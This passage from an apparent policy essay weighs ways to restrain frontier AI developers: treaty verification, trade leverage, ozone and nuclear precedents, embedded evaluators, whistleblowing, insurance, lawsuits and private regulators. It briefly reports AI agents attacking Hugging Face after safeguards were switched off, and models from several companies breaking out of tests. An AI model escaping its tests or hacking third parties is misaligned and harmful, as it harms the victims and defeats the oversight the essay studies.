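Hidden data centres are the greater worry. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Their figures for training speed imply that about 11,700 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and about 117 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. Under a treaty, agencies could therefore probably detect a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in American law, but a government might well be able to hide one just above the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴.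 The lower limit is still somewhat useful as a safety margin, because a government that slightly exceeded it would remain far below the frontier of 2026.

### Why countries stay out of treaties

Even perfect inspections cover only the countries that admit inspectors. The economist Scott Barrett studies why countries refuse to join treaties that would benefit them. No world government can make a country sign, so he argues that a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each country does better by joining than by staying out and by complying than by cheating. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) shows that such treaties tend to achieve little when many countries are involved and cooperation would bring large gains.

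A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose ten countries can each restrain their AI developers. A country that does so loses 2.5 points and gives every country, itself included, 1 point. If all ten take part, each gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points. But a country that leaves still gets 9 from the others' restraint and loses nothing, so it leaves. Others leave for the same reason until three remain. Those three get only 0.5 each, while the seven outsiders get 3. None of the three leaves, because the remaining two would then lose more from restraint than they gained, and the treaty would collapse.

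Members could change this result by refusing to sell chips to outsiders. If this lowered an outsider's payoff by 2, a country that left the group of ten would get 7 instead of 9. It would get 7.5 by staying, so all ten would stay. Any loss above 1.5 would be enough. But the members have to be willing to carry out the threat, and refusing sales costs them money too. Nvidia's lobbying against export controls suggests how much pressure they would face.

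The example is also an easier case than an AI race, because countries that stay out only avoid a burden. A country that kept developing AI while all the others stopped might gain a decisive military or economic lead, so the temptation to leave could grow as more countries joined. One outsider could also undo most of the benefit if it built an AI system that nobody could control.

### What the ozone and nuclear treaties achieved

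The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, got countries to join largely by limiting trade with non-members. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and money from rich members to switch to substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit, because they made joining more attractive as membership grew.

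Some companies still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 others traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Air samples had revealed the illegal production without anyone having to enter a factory, but they can't reveal a secret training run. The ozone treaty was also easier to accept because manufacturers could sell substitutes, while a country that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent substitute.

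The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies more on inspection. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, let the IAEA check their nuclear material and get access to civilian technology in return. The treaty has 191 parties, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. Its failures are instructive all the same:

- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.
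- Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Until then they had mostly checked the sites and materials that Iraq declared.
- North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not make it give up its weapons.

These failures include every form of defection, from refusal to join to breach and exit. Iraq's programme led the IAEA to seek access to undeclared sites, and the MIRI draft would allow such access through challenge inspections. North Korea's exit explains why the draft requires a country to give up its chips before leaving, though a government determined to leave would presumably ignore that too. The NPT could survive a few failures because one more nuclear state did not end the world. Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence outside the treaty as dangerous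 as a large nuclear war, so by their standard a regime with the NPT's record would be inadequate.

The ozone treaty is the better model for getting countries to join an AI regime, but the nuclear treaty is better for checking on them afterwards. Belfield's plan combines the two by letting countries take part in the chip trade only if they accept the agency's audits.

### China's rules on AI services

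China already reviews AI products before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must file its algorithm and pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on a set of questions the model should refuse. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing. The procedure works as a licence for release, though it resembles registration, because officials can keep a service off the market.

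China's approval rules have a different purpose from the treaty proposals. They require content to reflect "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns political and social harms. The rules exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a model of any size without approval as long as it doesn't offer it to the public. The narrow reading of the EU's AI Act would leave a similar gap.

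On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If "life cycle" includes training, Chinese law could come to cover the stage that matters most to a treaty.

China would bring useful experience to a joint regime because its developers are used to asking permission and its officials have reviewed hundreds of services. But neither Washington nor Beijing would have much reason to trust the other's regulators to report on their own state's projects. Better domestic law in either country would make a treaty easier to carry out, but the treaty would still need foreign inspectors.

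### Where diplomacy stands

President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese government kept the term "AI". The difference is harmless here, though a treaty would need both sides to define its subject in the same way.

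The agreed purpose of the talks is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which commits neither country to limit training, count chips or admit inspectors. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an escaped American model attacked Chinese computers and Beijing thought the attack was deliberate. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to a treaty and beyond in six stages, with secure communication between the two governments in the second and negotiations on training limits in the third.

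Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) in The Straits Times.

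G20 agreements normally have no legal force, so the compact would probably be a voluntary commitment between governments. It could still define what countries should report and who counts as an independent checker. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, as do Japan and South Korea. Taiwan does not, and the Netherlands takes part mainly through the European Union, so the G20 is poorly suited to setting rules for the chip supply chain.

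Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will also wait for international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Waiting avoids burdening British companies alone, but if every government waited, none would gain the experience that a treaty has to be based on. Belfield's sequence, which puts national rules first, seems more practical.

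### Power, surveillance and time

A regime with enough power to stop a determined government could also be abused. Under the MIRI draft, two countries could decide how much AI the rest of the world may develop, and technology that let governments disable chips remotely would give whoever controlled it power over other countries' economies. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist this. Belfield concedes that the Secure Chips Agreement might look like the NPT, which many countries resent for allowing some countries a dangerous technology and denying it to others.

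Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps ten people or fewer in control of it. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that would be accepting a definite concentration of power to prevent a speculative one. Splitting control would help in either case. For example, chips could shut down only with approval from a majority of several governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

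The surveillance would cover people as well as machines. To enforce the research ban, officials could interview scientists, monitor where they work and place auditors inside their organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A computer scientist might not know whether a more efficient algorithm was legal until after discovering it, whereas a chemist under an arms control treaty can usually tell a nerve agent from a medicine. Belfield's plan avoids most of these problems because it doesn't ban research, though its thresholds would become less effective as algorithms improved.

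Delay makes every version harder. Ansari estimates that control over chipmaking will remain concentrated enough to support a regime until between 2032 and 2036. If work on meters inside chips began in January 2027, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, possibly too late. The regime could also hasten its own decline, since a country that can't buy chips has more reason to make them. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the growth of a rival's chip industry.

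### A regime of chip producers

Governments may be able to get most of the benefit without signatures from all of the nearly 200 countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor might take a couple of years. Most of the remaining countries could not compete at the frontier without imported chips, so chip producers could restrain even those that did not sign by refusing to sell to them.

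The producers would have to accept the rules themselves, because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity and an agreement that restricted only exports would leave it largely unregulated. If backed by a binding American law, a group of five producers would probably provide most of the benefit of a universal regime in its first few years, mainly by covering the leading developers and keeping newcomers from catching up.

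China is the most important exception because it has its own chip industry, a large stock of foreign chips and developers close behind the Americans. A producers' agreement could slow China down but wouldn't reveal what its laboratories were training, and American companies would keep citing Chinese competition as a reason to go faster. The producers could start without China, as Belfield suggests, if they offered it chips in return for inspections from the beginning. China would have the most reason to accept while it still needs their chips.

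## What can restrain developers where no such regime exists

No treaty limits frontier AI, and in December 2026 no American agency could refuse a developer permission to train a model. Developers can still be restrained by the evaluators they let in, their own employees, the companies that supply, insure and buy from them, and the courts. Courts, unlike evaluators, can act without a developer's consent. This matters because competition can push developers to move as fast as the least careful company.

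### Evaluators with an employee's access

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined finished models, which is too late to catch an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the danger also depends on how well a company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone. An ordinary audit is similarly limited, because the auditor sees only what the company agrees to show.

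Amodei's promise of September 2026 was meant to go further. Evaluators would stay permanently instead of visiting before each launch, Nolan reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

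METR published its first results on 5 November, from work that began in August, before Amodei's promise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included some 15 interviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

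Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing how to automate AI research would speed up the race. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and only METR can tell the difference. METR was still free to state its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material.

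The evaluators' funding varies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic's other large evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it too could lose money if a finding frightened customers away.

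Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, its staff have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. More funding and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could address the first two problems, but only a law or a binding contract could stop Anthropic from revoking METR's authority.

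OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

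Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes. Employees with bad news would therefore often have to deliver it with OpenAI's knowledge, which will discourage those with the most to tell. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how redactions limit its conclusions. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

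Developers have some reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But at either company, evaluators such as METR and Apollo can only report the dangers they find and cannot stop a training run.

### What employees and rivals can reveal

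Employees can see what their company is doing without an invitation. Safety warnings that OpenAI had brushed aside became public because a newspaper obtained company emails, months before any embedded assessor arrived. The person who speaks up bears most of the burden, losing pay and shares and perhaps facing a lawsuit. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public.

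California's SB 53 now forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law makes whistleblowing safer but offers no financial reward. An employee might gain more by reporting that the company made a false statement to investors, since the Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants a share of what it collects. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public gives its staff a clearer route to such a reward, but only if they report that the company misled shareholders, not merely that it built something dangerous.

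Developers can also warn one another. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a way to defeat its safeguards, it can promptly warn the others so they can fix theirs. This works well when everyone benefits from the fix, but less well when a frank warning would embarrass the company that sends it. The forum has no inspectors to find out what members withhold.

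### Suppliers, insurers and customers

A cloud provider could cut off a developer's access to chips faster than any court could stop the developer. Ansari describes proposals for providers to verify their customers, keep records of customers' activity and enforce rules against them, much as banks screen customers for money laundering. These checks suit training better than everyday use of a finished model, because a large training run is a long job for one identifiable customer, while everyday use consists of enormous numbers of small, often automated requests.

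Ansari finds that 15 of 20 methods for overseeing deployed models use technology already in commercial operation. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a well-resourced state. Cloud providers may not want to cooperate either. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in the developers that rent their chips, and cutting off OpenAI or Anthropic would mean losing one of their largest customers. Google and Meta train on their own hardware, so each is both supplier and developer. American law requires data centres to check whether a customer has Chinese owners, but not whether a domestic customer's training run is safe.

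Insurers have a more direct interest in safety, since they pay for accidents. An insurer could demand audits, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst. If a policy covers $500 million and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 2% a year, the cover costs about $10 million a year before overheads. A developer that halves the risk saves $5 million a year, which would pay for many safety tests. But the developer in the earlier example of fines gained $83 million in revenue by releasing a model a month early, so the discount wouldn't be enough to make it wait.

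Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s, when makers of vaccines and aircraft, among many others, struggled to get any cover. In late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If the law required frontier developers to carry insurance, a refusal would work like a refused licence, but without such a law developers can go uninsured.

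Large customers could use contracts to restrain developers, though few seem to have thought this through. A bank or hospital group could write a developer's published safety framework into its contract, with a right to see test results and to leave without penalty after a breach. That would make a voluntary commitment enforceable in court. But most customers care about their own data and whether the product works. A catastrophe would mainly hurt other people, so a buyer has little reason to pay extra to prevent one. A powerful buyer can also press a developer to loosen its restrictions, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

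### Suing the developer

Liability is the main way left to coerce a developer that has agreed to nothing. OpenAI faced a series of such cases in 2026:

- Florida sued in June, and on 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary order against the company (WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026)). The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*.
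- On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued over the attack on Hugging Face.
- In October eight state attorneys general sued over harm to users, including dangerous medical advice.
- On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over Hugging Face as well. Bonta likens OpenAI's conduct to a public nuisance and wants a judge to change its practices and impose financial penalties, as Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reports.

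LASST brought its case in its own name, not as a class action for the victims. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST argues that OpenAI switched off its agents' safeguards against hacking and set them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It wants an injunction, a court order forbidding the conduct in future. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that, under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant can't defend itself by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". This largely settles attribution, one of the harder steps in enforcing any rule on AI.

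Florida's request comes closest to a training licence. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). If a judge agreed, somebody outside the company would have to approve its safeguards before it built anything new. But the order would bind only OpenAI. Its rivals could carry on, including Anthropic and Meta, whose models had also broken out of tests. OpenAI had a point when it complained that California's suit singled it out for a problem other companies share. A lawsuit can impose a heavy burden on one firm without slowing its competitors, though a ruling that other courts followed would eventually apply to them too.

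Courts have settled very little so far. Florida's request had not halted OpenAI's work by November, when the company released new models. In an earlier case, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could proceed with a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, which left that question unresolved. Ball notes that the vast majority of injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they establish few facts and little precedent.

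### Why damages fit a catastrophe poorly

Even a quick court could take from a company only what the company has. OpenAI was worth about $730 billion in early 2026. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage, and a precaution would cut its probability by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to the world but at most $7.3 billion to OpenAI's shareholders, who can lose no more than the value of the company. If the precaution costs $20 billion, a company that considers only its own losses will skip it, even if it is certain it would lose in court.

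Compensation also requires surviving victims, working courts and proof of what caused the harm. A pathogen designed with a chatbot's help, for example, wouldn't show which company developed the chatbot. Some legal scholars propose that courts impose extra damages after near misses, so that a company pays for the catastrophe it risked while it still can. The Hugging Face incident might be a good case for trying this. A judge would still have to set damages for a disaster that didn't happen, and two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

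Liability is better suited to ordinary accidents, but even there it is wasteful. Ball cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in injury suits reaches the victims, compared with 85% under a federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

### A pledge that waits for every rival

Developers could also restrain one another by contract. If a pledge binds nobody until both firms have signed, neither has a reason to refuse, because refusing yields 6 in the earlier payoff table and joint compliance yields 10. Either firm could still gain by signing, waiting for the pledge to take effect and then secretly defecting, which yields 14.

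A deposit can fix that. Each firm gives a sum, D, to an independent holder and forfeits it if an inspector catches the firm cheating. If the chance of detection is 50%, a firm that cheats on a careful rival earns 14 − 0.5D on average. When D exceeds 8, that is less than the 10 it would earn by complying. With a deposit of 9, for example, cheating earns 9.5. Complying is also better if the rival cheats, because it earns 4 instead of 1.5. As with a fine, better inspection would allow a smaller sum.

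Inspectors' mistakes increase the deposit needed. If inspectors wrongly condemn an honest firm 10% of the time, the deposit must exceed 10, and honest firms lose about 1 each on average. They still do better than the 6 they would earn without a pledge. The sums look manageable in real money. If the developer that gains $83 million from an early release has a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $166 million to deter it, which is less than 1% of its $20 billion in yearly revenue.

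The difficulty is deciding which developers must sign the pledge. If it needs the signatures of xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, any one of them can cancel it by doing nothing. If it needs only the four or five leaders, the others can exploit it. The signatories would also have to agree on who declares a breach. Embedded evaluators are the natural candidates, but a company that can redact their evidence could make it hard to justify taking its deposit. The deposits also depend on a contract that antitrust law might make unenforceable. Anthropic has made a loosely similar promise to match its competitors if all of them can show that they have contained the risk, but it involves no deposit and no inspector to decide when the condition is met.

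### Private regulators with a public licence

Dean Ball's framework of April 2025 makes the most developed case for leaving most oversight to private bodies. Ball builds on the argument that the technology outpaces official rules, adding that the danger is greatest during the transition, when government knows least. A threshold written for one kind of model soon fails to cover the next, as rules based on training compute failed to cover the first reasoning models. A single regulator also tends to add rules and costs over time, and if it chooses badly, the mistake affects everyone. Several private bodies could try different methods, recruit better staff, use AI to monitor AI, and work across borders more easily than a government can.

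Under the framework, a legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators, which developers can choose to join. Each regulator writes safety and security standards and audits its members once a year. In return, members are protected from injury suits over what other people do with their models. Ball thinks those suits are a poor tool because almost any human act could count as a foreseeable use of a machine that thinks. He also points out that people don't sue the telephone company when a swindler uses the telephone.

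Ball anticipates the objection that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. If a regulator ignores its members' failings, the commission can revoke its licence, and then every member loses its protection from lawsuits, even those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has good reason to avoid a lax regulator and to care how its fellow members behave. The threat is credible against a small regulator, but if all the leading developers had joined the same one, the commission might hesitate to expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

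The state does more in this scheme than its name suggests. A legislature has to pass it, a public commission has to license and investigate the regulators, and courts have to decide whether a developer has lost its protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Most importantly, the reward is relief from lawsuits, which gives a developer a reason to join only if the courts are a real threat to it. Companies couldn't set up the scheme by themselves, because they can't grant each other immunity from lawsuits by the people they harm.

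The protection also leaves out the kind of accident that caused widespread alarm in 2026, because developers would remain liable for what their own models do during testing or internal use. Ball, a leading critic of AI liability, agrees with the people now suing on this point. More than a year before the Hugging Face incident, he wrote that OpenAI "could and likely should" face liability if a model escaped testing and began defrauding people. But a company whose main risk is an escape would gain less by joining, and frontier companies may soon be in that position.

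### Ranked by force against an unwilling developer

The ranking below asks what each means can do to a developer that wants no part in it, starting with the strongest.

| Means | Who checks | Who pays | What the unwilling developer faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Judges and juries | The parties, or taxpayers when a state sues | Damages, or an order to stop |
| Cloud providers | The provider | The provider and its customers | Loss of rented chips, if the provider is willing |
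| Whistleblowers | Employees | Mostly the employee | Exposure, and evidence for a court |
| Insurers and large buyers | Their own reviewers | The developer or the buyer | Higher costs or lost contracts |
| Certified private regulators (proposed) | A body licensed by the state | Probably the developers | Continued exposure to lawsuits |
| Conditional pledge with a deposit (proposed) | An agreed inspector | The signatories | Nothing, unless it signs |
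| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Outsiders the developer admits | The developer or donors | Suspicion, if it shuts them out |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | The members | Fewer warnings from its peers |

Cloud providers rank below the courts because they can't cut off a developer that owns its chips and have little desire to cut off one that rents them. They could arguably rank first, since they can disconnect a developer in minutes, while a court case takes years. Whistleblowers have no power of their own, but they rank fairly high because a developer can dismiss an evaluator but can't build a model without employees, and what employees reveal can supply the proof that a lawsuit needs.

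The ranking of restraints changes for a developer that cooperates at first and later regrets it. A deposit becomes one of the strongest, because the company has already handed over the money. Embedded evaluators also become a stronger restraint, because expelling them would be public, and investors, legislators and the other signatories of a pledge would notice.
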